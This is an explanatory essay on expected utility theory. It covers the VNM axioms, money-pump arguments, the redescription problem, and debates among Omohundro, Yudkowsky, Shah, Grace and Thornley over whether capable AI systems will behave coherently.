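# Can agents succeed while breaking the axioms of expected utility?

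## The axioms, and what it means to be far from them

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under risk. It concerns choices among lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a coin toss for £10 or an operation with a 2% death rate. An agent that follows the theory behaves as though it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. They proved that an agent behaves this way if and only if its preferences meet four fairly simple conditions, now called the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.

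Economists use expected utility theory to model consumers and investors, many philosophers treat it as a standard of rationality, and some AI safety researchers use it to predict what very capable machines will be like. But people routinely break the axioms, and many of them still seem to do fairly well. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can break the axioms badly and still succeed, partly because they mean different things by "break", "badly" and "succeed".

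### The four axioms

X ≻ Y means that the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it likes X at least as much as Y. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A graduate breaks this axiom if she can't rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still can't when the hospital adds £500 to the salary.
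- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A tenant breaks it if he shrugs off £50 of rent for a shorter commute, and so prefers a £950 flat to a £900 one and a £1,000 flat to the £950 one, but balks at a gap of £100 and prefers the £900 flat to the £1,000 one.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then a mixture of X and Z with little enough Z in it beats Y, and a mixture with little enough X in it loses to Y. A man breaks it if he prefers £20 to £10 and £10 to death, yet would refuse to swap his £10 for a £20 note that came with any chance of death at all, however tiny.
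- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any p above zero. A diner breaks it if she prefers fish to steak, but orders the steak on hearing that either order has the same one-in-three chance of arriving as soup.

Someone who is indifferent between two careers will take whichever one comes with a small bonus. The £500 doesn't sway the graduate, so she has no ranking of the two careers, rather than ranking them equally.

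Nobody much resembles the diner, but a great many people break independence in a less silly way. The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic case, and Wolfgang Schwarz gives a version of it in *Why MEU?*, a chapter of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* ("MEU" is short for maximizing expected utility). Someone draws a ball from an urn of 100, and you choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

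| | 80 red | 19 green | 1 blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people take B over A, since they will probably get nothing either way and B has the larger prize. They also take C over D, since C is a sure £1,000. But the green and blue columns are the same in both problems. Only the red column changes, and within each problem it is identical for the two options, so by independence it shouldn't affect the choice. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices, because taking B over A requires 0.19u(£1,200) + 0.01u(£0) to be greater than 0.20u(£1,000), and taking C over D requires it to be smaller.

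The axioms don't all have the same standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think it governs the judgements an agent has but doesn't require the agent to have one about everything. Most decision theorists adopt a weaker requirement from Richard Jeffrey, that an agent's missing preferences could be filled in without breaking the other requirements, above all transitivity. The graduate may well pass this test, but the tenant can't, because preferences he already has break those requirements.

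### What the theorem proves

The theorem runs in both directions. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when the expected utility of X is higher, where

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

and the p's are the probabilities that X gives to the outcomes o₁ to oₙ.

To derive utilities from an agent's preferences, we give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and playing a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. Continuity guarantees that there is such a p. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with the equivalent gamble between best and worst, which leaves a single overall chance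 of getting the best outcome. This chance is the lottery's expected utility. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent's preferences form one order from top to bottom. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, because multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged.

So the theorem is about how preferences can be described. Even a few outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, and if the axioms hold, one number per outcome is enough to recover every preference among those lotteries. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Demski is careful to say only that preferences satisfying the axioms must be *representable* as the maximization of expected utility.

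In the standard approach, as the post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* explains, the agent's preferences come first, and they turn out to look *as if* the agent had weighed utilities by probabilities. The agent doesn't prefer one act to another because its expected utility is higher. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a departure from this theory that starts from the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

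The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, but the formalism doesn't require this, and many later theorists read them as the agent's degrees of belief. The theorem contains nothing about winning or losing, so showing that an agent that breaks an axiom will do badly requires a further argument. One such argument is the money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it surely worse off.

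### Procedure, choice pattern and objective

People arguing about expected utility tend to confuse three things: an agent's procedure (the steps it takes to reach a choice), its choice pattern (what it would choose from each set of options), and the objective (the standard by which somebody judges its results). The axioms apply only to the choice pattern.

An agent's choices can satisfy the axioms perfectly even if its decision procedure doesn't use utilities. Suppose a gambler only encounters raffles for the same prize and always buys the ticket with the best chance of winning. Her choices satisfy all four axioms, with utility 1 for the prize and 0 for no prize, but all she does is compare percentages. A foraging animal with one fixed habit might also satisfy the axioms in the right environment.

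An agent can also follow a procedure that maximizes expected utility and still appear to violate the axioms. For example, a program might estimate the expected utility of each lottery by simulating it a hundred times, then pick the lottery with the highest estimate. Because the estimates are noisy, a program choosing between pairs of three lotteries with nearly equal value will sometimes pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Someone who looked only at these choices would record a violation of transitivity.

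Conforming to the axioms doesn't guarantee good results either, because the utilities are derived from whatever preferences the agent has. An animal that always preferred less food to more could satisfy every axiom and still starve. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives a real example, though it concerns probability judgements rather than preferences. Somebody who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, has perfectly coherent beliefs. A similar belief in the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed antiretroviral treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Somebody who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to its denial is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9%, but would have provided the drugs.

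The example shows that coherence isn't sufficient for success. It is much weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless, because it compares an enormous factual error with an arithmetical slip of less than one percentage point. A fair test would need a highly incoherent agent.

Arkes and colleagues want to judge behaviour by real-world criteria such as health, wealth, accuracy and survival. They cite decision analysts who consider this a mistake because a good decision can turn out badly. The analysts have a point about single cases, since even a drunk driver may get home safely. But their objection doesn't apply to success as this report understands it, which is judged by a procedure's results over many occasions, or by the whole distribution of results it could be expected to produce.

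An agent can conform to the axioms without maximizing the expected amount of money, or of anything else one can count, and confusing the two makes violations look more common than they are. Schwarz considers a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. It is worth £200 on average, but a cautious person might still prefer a sure £100. If her utilities for £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure £100 has a utility of 1, so her caution doesn't violate the axioms. A violation requires a pattern of choices that no set of utilities for money can fit, like the one in Allais's urn.

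### How far is far?

How far an agent is from the axioms depends on which axiom it violates, how often, by how much, and how much worse off the violation leaves it. An agent can be far from the axioms in one of these senses and close in another.

The simplest measure of how often an agent breaks the axioms is its rate of preference cycles, which is the share of all triples of options in which it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that decided each of the three pairs by tossing a coin would produce eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. Chance alone would therefore give a cycle rate of 25%, and a rate of 5% is far below that.

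Economists use shopping data to measure how inconsistent a person's choices are and how much the inconsistency costs. Suppose a shopper spends £10 on basket X in a week when basket Y costs £9. The next week prices have changed, and she spends £10 on Y when X costs only £8. Each week she rejected the cheaper basket, even though she bought that same basket in the other week. If she always prefers to have more money left over, no fixed ranking of the two baskets can explain both choices.

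Afriat's efficiency index, named after the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how far all her budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If both budgets were cut to just under 90%, she could no longer have afforded Y in the first week, so her choice that week would not count as a rejection of Y. Her index is therefore 0.9, where 1 means full consistency. The money-pump cost is what a trader could extract by exploiting the inconsistency, usually given as a share of spending. A trader could buy each basket in the week when it was cheaper and sell it to her at the price she paid, making £2 on X and £1 on Y. The total of £3 is 15% of the £20 she spent.

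These measures miss some violations. Someone who makes the Allais choices may still rank all lotteries transitively, so their cycle rate is zero even though they violate independence. We could measure that kind of violation by how many pounds we would have to add to the £1,200 in D before the person gave up the sure £1,000. Gaps in preference are harder to detect, because the graduate has to do something after university, and a record of what she did looks like a preference. The gap would show only if we offered her a series of small bonuses and none of them changed her choice.

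How often people violate the axioms and how much they lose by it don't change together either. Arkes and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. When the experimenters traded against these reversals for profit, the average loss per reversal fell by 39%. The reversals were rare to begin with and became no rarer, so counting them alone would not have shown that the participants had learned anything.

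### The redescription problem

All of this assumes that we can tell when two options are the same, and the economist Amartya Sen gave an example where that is not obvious. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Adding a second apple to the menu therefore reverses her choice between an apple and nothing.

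*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) points out that this pair of choices breaks most of the standard consistency conditions. One of them, which Sen himself formulated, requires that the option you choose from a large menu also be your choice from any smaller menu that contains it. Any agent that ranks its options once and always takes the top one satisfies this condition. The guest violates it, even though there is nothing wrong with her choices.

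A quick way to remove the violation is to count "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different outcomes. She then ranks taking an apple and leaving one above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, drew a more drastic conclusion. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" because, he argued, nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

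Bossert and Suzumura propose a compromise. They describe the apple the same way on every menu, but add to the description of the situation a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. The guest's list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when it is the last one. Her choices count as consistent if a single ranking explains what she picks among the options the norm allows, and ranking an apple above nothing does so. This works well for the guest, but Bossert and Suzumura put almost no restriction on the list, requiring only that at least one option on every menu stays open. A long enough list could forbid everything except what the agent in fact chose, which would make any agent consistent. To prevent that, we need to know from elsewhere which norms the guest really follows, as Sen argued.

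Sometimes redescribing the outcomes is plainly right. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If he had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have stayed at home. You learn something about your host from the extra option, so tea with him is no longer the outcome you thought it was.

Schwarz applies the same treatment to Allais's urn, which is a less clear case. Getting nothing is infuriating if you choose D and the blue ball comes up, because you had a 99% chance of at least £1,000, whereas if you choose B you expected little else. Once the outcomes include this frustration, it is easy to find utilities that fit the choices. One might object that some people would make the same choices even if the draw took place after their death and the money went to their children. Nobody would then be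 frustrated, since the children knew nothing of the gamble. Schwarz responds by describing the outcome instead as "£0, after running a risk one could have avoided".

He also discusses the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", an expected utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the coin toss is worth the average of the two and an average can't exceed both. If "gets it by a fair toss" is a separate outcome, the preference is consistent with expected utility.

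Schwarz accepts this because he sees no reason why a rational agent shouldn't care about fairness or risk. But he acknowledges that von Neumann's way of measuring utilities then stops working, since it requires lotteries over the outcomes themselves, and a lottery with the prize "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery" is contradictory. He also acknowledges that the principle no longer rules out any behaviour by itself, because we can always suppose that an agent has a basic desire to behave that way. Economists generally avoid this by letting outcomes include only material goods. Their theory then makes predictions, but the mother violates its axioms. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat redescription as a defensive strategy and examine how well it handles Sen's examples, Allais's, and Daniel Ellsberg's, in which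 the chances are unknown.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pushed the point as far as it goes. Let an outcome be a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does in it. Now take any agent you like. Its behaviour amounts to a policy, a rule that gives an action a for every history h so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add this up over time. The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. (If some actions could end the world early, the definition needs a small patch: zero for ever after the first deviation.) So the agent maximizes expected utility perfectly, whatever it does. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a flawless maximizer of twitching exactly when it twitches. The tenant is one as well, even if he pays a fee to move from flat to flat in a circle for the rest of his life. He has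 the utility function of a man who wants precisely that.

Shah was arguing against the inference from "advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximizer" to "advanced AI will have goals, and probably dangerous ones". If every possible machine fits the first description, the second doesn't follow from it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about what coherence arguments imply for AI, but the construction is hard to fault. It shows that the axioms don't rule out any behavior when they are applied to whole histories.

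The polite guest counts as irrational if we describe outcomes too coarsely, and nobody does if we describe them too finely. We can't work out the right level of detail from the choices alone, so the question of whether an agent can break the axioms and succeed has no definite meaning until we fix the outcomes. Since the question is about success, it is natural to use the objective to fix them. From here on, an outcome is whatever the objective measures, and two results that score the same on it are the same outcome. If we judge an investor by wealth, outcomes are sums of money, and if we judge an animal by survival, they are living and dying. The guest breaks the axioms if we judge her by apples eaten, but not if we judge her by her standing with the host. The tenant who pays to go round in circles ends up in his original flat with less money, and under any objective that counts rent and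 commuting time, we can't justify his choices by saying that he enjoyed the moves.

A drawback of judging choices against an objective is that an agent may care about things the objective leaves out, as the mother cares about fairness, and will then count as a violator without having made any mistake. So a violation in this sense is relative to a particular objective, and whether it is also a fault needs a separate argument. The objective also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the choices. Otherwise someone could pick an objective to fit the choices, just as they could redescribe the outcomes to fit them.

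Once the outcomes are fixed, there are four main positions on whether breaking the axioms is compatible with success. The first is that an agent that breaks them will, in some series of choices, end up with less than it could have had, and that competition or learning will tend to eliminate the violations. The second is that an agent that keeps to its plans, or remembers what it has already turned down, can break an axiom without ever following a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that some other available plan beats in at least one circumstance and at least equals in all the rest. The third, held by those who study decision-making in its natural setting, is that in some environments a simple procedure with inconsistent choices gets better results than a consistent one. The fourth is that an agent with little time, memory or precision can't run the ideal procedure, and the best one it can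 run may break the axioms.

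## The case that departures are costly

Much of the argument that violating the axioms harms an agent comes from work on AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design derived from von Neumann's work in economics. He extended this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and act roughly like rational economic agents unless somebody takes explicit steps to prevent this.

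Omohundro gives a simple example in a conference version of the argument, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). A program that only plays chess never has to weigh one goal against another. If its owners also want it to play checkers, it has to choose between the games, so it has to decide how much a win at one is worth relative to a win at the other. A utility function records those weights. He expects that a system that can inspect and rewrite itself will resolve such conflicts.

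The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the general form of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), though he denies that the theorems it relies on exist. The first premise is that an agent we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue them. If both are true, such systems will look like expected utility maximizers. Most of the support for the first premise comes from money pumps.

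### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 with three possible jobs. Job A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the preferred job has more prestige and pays only slightly less. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 is a lot of money.

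Suppose he holds A and will pay $1 for any swap he likes. The dean offers him C, and he pays. The dean offers him B in place of C, and he pays again. Then the dean offers him A in place of B. He now has the job he started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can begin again. (Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a time and makes $60 on the first lap.)

The obvious objection is that the academic ought to see this coming. Schwarz and Gustafsson both work through what happens if he does. Reasoning backwards, he sees that if he held B, he would pay to return to A, so buying B means ending up with A and $3 less. He would rather stop at C, having paid $1. He also prefers C to A at that price, so he buys C and refuses every later offer. There is nothing wrong with paying $1 for a job he likes better than his original one.

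The simple money pump works only on an agent that can't see past the current offer or doesn't know which offers will follow. Gustafsson concedes that the argument therefore isn't very convincing, since anyone can lose money to somebody who knows more than they do.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a money pump that works even against an agent with foresight, as long as the exploiter is persistent. In Gustafsson's version, a dean repeats any offer that an academic rejects, up to three offers in all. The academic foresees that he will eventually give in, so he accepts the whole circle of trades. The weak point is that he has to predict what he would do after making an irrational choice, when he would have little reason to trust himself to choose rationally next time.

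Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to avoid this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. Gustafsson's later book has a pump that avoids it. The dean says he will go away for good if the academic pays him $1 to keep A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B. If the academic refuses that too, the dean will offer a free swap of A for C.

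At the last offer the academic would take C, since he prefers it to A. So the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and paying a dollar to keep A. He prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so he pays, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Here the academic knows and foresees everything, and he pays because of his foresight. He never has to predict what he would do after a blunder, because he reasons that he should pay at once, and paying ends the game. If the academic's preferences stay the same however much he has lost, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until the academic pays over $1 million for a job he already had.

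The academic could try to escape by saying that "A for $1, when I could have had it free" is worse than plain "A for $1", and that he prefers B to the worse one. This is the redescription problem again. Gustafsson replies that we should count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Fixing the outcomes by an objective gives the same answer here, because a salary, a title and a missing dollar are the same whatever else was on offer. Gustafsson's more important assumption is that only the options still open should affect a choice. People who believe in sticking to a plan reject it.

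### A pump for Allais preferences

Money pumps against agents that violate independence need an element of chance. For example, an agent might face a draw from 100 numbered tickets and have two preferences. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because the odds are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. It also prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, because it would hate to end up with nothing.

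The first pair of options is the second pair with an added 89% chance that each option yields nothing, so by independence the agent should rank both pairs the same way. The agent's pattern of preferences differs slightly from the one in Allais's urn, but people usually call both Allais preferences.

The agent starts with a contract that pays $1 million if the ticket drawn is numbered 1 to 11. It pays a dealer $1,000 to exchange this for a contract that pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10. Somebody then draws a ticket and announces only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, the agent has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and it pays another $1,000 to have a sure $1 million instead.

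| Ticket | Never trades | Makes the first trade only | Makes every trade it likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | $1,000,000 | $4,999,000 | $998,000 |
| 11 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $998,000 |
| 12–100 | $0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The agent that makes every trade it likes does worse on every ticket than if it had never traded. Making only the first trade is a sensible gamble, so the loss comes from reversing it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the same kind of example with an agent that pays a penny to flip a switch and another penny to flip it back.

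An agent with foresight wouldn't fall for this either. If it knows that it will want the sure million later, it won't pay to get rid of it now. So Gustafsson again puts the payment first. This time the agent starts with the 10% chance of $5 million. For $1,000, the dealer will make no further offer. If the agent refuses to pay and the number turns out to be 11 or lower, he will offer to swap its contract for a sure $1 million, at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay effectively leaves it with an 11% chance of $1 million. It likes that less than the 10% chance of $5 million minus $1,000, so it pays. Whichever number comes up, it ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had turned down both offers.

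The choices in Allais's urn require a money pump with more steps, because we can't infer from them what the agent would choose once the red balls were ruled out. Gustafsson starts with a coin toss that decides which of the two problems the agent will face. In either problem, the agent begins with the option it likes less and would pay a fee to swap. But swapping in both cases leaves its overall odds of each prize exactly as they were before the toss, so the fee gains it nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid the later one.

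Yudkowsky also explains what an agent would have to do to become consistent. With the numbers used here, it should ask whether an extra $4 million would improve its life at least a tenth as much as the first $1 million. If so, it should take the gamble in both problems, and if not, in neither. He accepts the reply that the good feeling of certainty is worth something, but in his version the feeling lasts one minute, and he doubts anyone should give up a good chance of several million dollars for it. That seems right for a person who would enjoy the money, though taking the sure million doesn't by itself violate the axioms.

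The case is weaker for the two remaining axioms. The graduate who can't rank medicine against music, with or without an extra £500, might swap the hospital job with the £500 for a career in music, and then swap that for the hospital job without the £500. She would lose £500 without ever acting against a preference. But she doesn't have to accept either swap, and the exploiter may end up having only exchanged one career for another. Gustafsson has a more complicated pump that does force her to pay, but it relies on a rule of caution that forbids taking an option if it could leave her with something worse than what she can have now and couldn't leave her with anything better.

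Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump against agents who violate continuity. A man who won't risk death for a £20 note would pay £10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, and the same £10 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. This looks like a bad deal, but he does get a lower risk of death for his money.

### Waste without an exploiter

Hardly anyone meets someone like Gustafsson's dean, but the argument also works without him. In an example from Omohundro, which Yudkowsky repeats, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, so they keep taking taxis from one city to the next. Each time they complete the circuit, they are back where they began with less time and money, even though no driver has cheated them.

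Yudkowsky's main example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000 and save three lives, pay $1 million for a liver transplant and save one, or spend $10,000 on teaching nurses to insert central lines hygienically and save an expected hundred. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, swapping the two would save an expected 99 more lives and leave him with an extra $990,000.

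The same goes for smaller gaps. If a hospital spends $1 million per life in one ward while another turns away patients it could save for $500,000 each, it can move $1 million to the second ward and save two people instead of one. The hospital has saved as many lives as it can only when no such move is left, and by then it is behaving as though it had a single price for a life. The administrator needn't have a price in mind. He may find the idea offensive and just keep moving money until he can't see how to save anyone else. A range of prices may fit his choices, and the rule fails for projects too big for the budget.

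The administrator might object that he doesn't value all lives equally, and that he would give up several old people to save a child. Yudkowsky shows that this doesn't solve the problem, using the example of Alice, who trades fruit. She starts with eight apples and one orange, and trades the eight apples for two oranges. She then trades one orange for two apples and another for three, which leaves her with five apples and one orange. Any one of these trades might be reasonable, depending on how much she likes oranges, but together they leave her with three fewer apples and nothing in return. An administrator who trades old patients for young ones at one rate in January and another in June can lose lives in the same way.

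This seems to me a better argument than the money pumps for anyone interested in success, because budgets and prices are far more common than deans like Gustafsson's. But it doesn't support all four axioms. An administrator could pay the same price per life in every ward when the results are certain, and still make Allais's choices when they are uncertain.

To cover uncertainty, Yudkowsky cites the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, any rule for acting on observations either amounts to Bayesian updating from some prior (a starting set of probabilities) or is strictly dominated by a rule that does. He admits that he can't reduce this to a simple demonstration, and that his own examples give reasons to expect a theorem but don't prove one.

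The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, reviewing *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, complains that critics keep attacking the wrong target. He points out that Yudkowsky never mentions the VNM theorem, and that it is debatable whether that theorem is a coherence theorem. He has a point, because Wald's theorem is about losses and the VNM theorem isn't. But Wald's theorem assumes that there is a number for how bad each decision would be in each state of the world, and that rules are compared by their average score. Someone with Allais preferences objects to judging risks by their average, so a theorem that assumes this standard can't show that they are wrong.

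*Why you must maximize expected utility* gives a different argument, one that doesn't need an exploiter. It describes an agent whose choice at 12:01 depends on whether it had a chance to choose differently at 11:59. Such an agent might never lose money to anyone. But if it wants to save as many lives as possible, it's hard to see why an option that is no longer available should affect which plan is best now. On this view, the axioms describe what it means to steer the future in a consistent direction, and the money pump is only a vivid way to show that an agent isn't doing so.

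### The pressure towards consistency

None of this shows that inconsistent agents do badly in practice or die out. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He thinks that whether you are rational can't depend on luck, so preferences that would make you pay and get nothing in return in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never comes up. He may well be right about rationality, but the academic could still have a long and prosperous career.

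Grace fills this gap with an argument about incentives. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits him to evenings. The owner can't attend the morning classes, so he now pays $6 a week for what he used to get for $5.

Shah's construction gives a utility function that fits this series of purchases perfectly. Grace answers that the program was presumably not built to want that exact series. It wants its owner to have a gym and to have money, and it weighs the two differently from one purchase to the next. By its own standards, it is wasting a dollar a week. If it can examine and change itself, this waste gives it a reason to do so. If it can't, its makers have a reason to retrain it, and if they don't, customers have a reason to buy a rival program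 that gets the same membership for $5. Grace calls the combined effect of such incentives a force for coherence.

She also guesses where the force leads. A creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve, and very unlikely to turn into Shah's twitching robot. So a reformed agent should resemble the old one but waste less, which makes it better at getting what it already wanted. This seems to me a good reply to Shah, as far as it goes, because some behaviours can be more likely than others even if every behaviour fits some utility function.

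The strength of this argument depends on the losses that agents actually face. Money pumps that work on agents that look ahead are hard to set up in practice. The dealer has to know the agent's preferences, and the agent has to believe that the dealer will make the later offers, even though the dealer earns nothing from them. Simpler pumps don't require this, but they work only on agents that don't look ahead.

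Ordinary waste is much more common, though examples are easier to find for some axioms than for others. Anyone who buys two things at inconsistent rates can lose by it. Losing through Allais preferences surely happens too, but less often, because you have to pay for a plan before getting some news and pay again to undo it afterwards. A firm might do this if it paid a fee to cancel its storm insurance in spring, when the risk seemed remote, and another to restore it when a storm began to form.

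The losses also vary greatly in size. In the ticket example the agent loses an average of $1,110, about 1% of its original contract's average value of $110,000. The academic's cycle looks much worse because the dean can repeat it, but almost anyone would notice before going round a hundred times. Once he notices, he can stop dealing with the dean, which costs him nothing and leaves his preferences still cyclic. Some cycles are also barely worth exploiting. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who gets into a cycle much as the tenant did. She prefers one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, because she can't taste a difference of one lump, but she can tell three from one and prefers three.

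We have to weigh these losses against what an agent gives up to become consistent. For the hospital, the gap between $100 and $1 million per life would justify a great deal of accounting, but a gap of a few per cent might not. The academic has to give up one of three preferences he actually holds. Yudkowsky notes that three options can be consistently ordered in at least six ways, and the argument doesn't favour any of them. Grace isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, though she guesses that many do in practice.

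Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. He still argues that a powerful machine's remaining mistakes would be too subtle for humans to spot, so it would look coherent to us. He may be right, but this is only a claim about what we would notice. The machine could still violate the axioms quite badly in ways we can't follow.

If the pressure toward coherence comes from losses that agents actually suffer, it should be uneven. It should act quickly on a trading firm that quotes two prices for the same bond, and hardly at all on someone's opinions about lotteries that nobody will ever offer them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, and denies that such systems must conform to the axioms.

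Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is either. She points out that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on us can't have been overwhelming. She adds that other pressures may have pushed the other way, since hypocrisy can be useful to a social animal. She doesn't think we can infer much about machines from the human record, because machines have already learned to do some things in far less time than evolution took, and they may be able to change their own preferences much more easily than we can.

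## The case that axioms can be broken without loss

The argument that capable AI systems will be coherent rests on the premise that an agent we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. By 2023, AI safety writers had been claiming for about fifteen years that certain theorems prove this premise. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves it.

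Losses don't appear in the VNM theorem, so it can't establish the premise on its own. The same is true of the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do show a sure loss, but only for agents with inconsistent probabilities, and someone with consistent probabilities can still have the academic's circular preferences about jobs. The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without such preferences will lose anything.

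One commenter objected that nobody had to accept Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, under which only a theorem that establishes this exact premise would count. Thornley answered that the argument needs the premise and that none of the theorems establishes it, whatever we call them. He also quoted eight passages to show that earlier writers had used the term, or described such results, the way he did.

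The objection leaves room for the more modest claim that the complete class theorem is a coherence theorem for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The dispute is then about whether an agent can safely do without completeness.

Thornley thinks completeness can be broken without loss, and that this undermines much of the rest of the argument, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. But by Gustafsson's own account, one version of his pump for independence doesn't. It works against an agent that strictly prefers X to Y but reverses that strict preference when each is mixed with the same third lottery, as the agent in the ticket example does. That agent would still be vulnerable if it had incomplete preferences between other options.

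### Remembering what you turned down

The graduate could lose £500 by swapping the hospital job with the bonus (A) for the career in music (B), and then B for the hospital job without the bonus (A−).

Thornley's rule is never to choose an option if you earlier turned down one that you strictly prefer to it. When the graduate swaps A for B, she turns down A. She prefers A to A−, so the rule then excludes A−, and she refuses the second swap and keeps B, a career in music. She preferred none of the other available options to B. She also never acted against a preference, because she had none between B and A−, and the rule only determined which of the two she picked.

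Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to take an option it likes less than another one on offer, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last of them. Suppose the graduate turned down A and now has to choose between two jobs, P and Q. The rule excludes P, because she prefers A to P, and leaves only Q, which she likes even less than P. By transitivity she also prefers A to Q. Everything she could get by giving up A was therefore worse than A, and since she could foresee this, she would have kept A.

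Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, but he doesn't think rationality requires this. By the time the graduate chooses between B and A−, she can no longer have A, and he thinks this lost opportunity should not affect her choice. He therefore sees nothing irrational in taking A−. But he sees nothing irrational in keeping B either, and this is enough for Thornley, who is asking what a capable agent will do. An agent that can rule out a loss without going against any of its preferences has good reason to do so.

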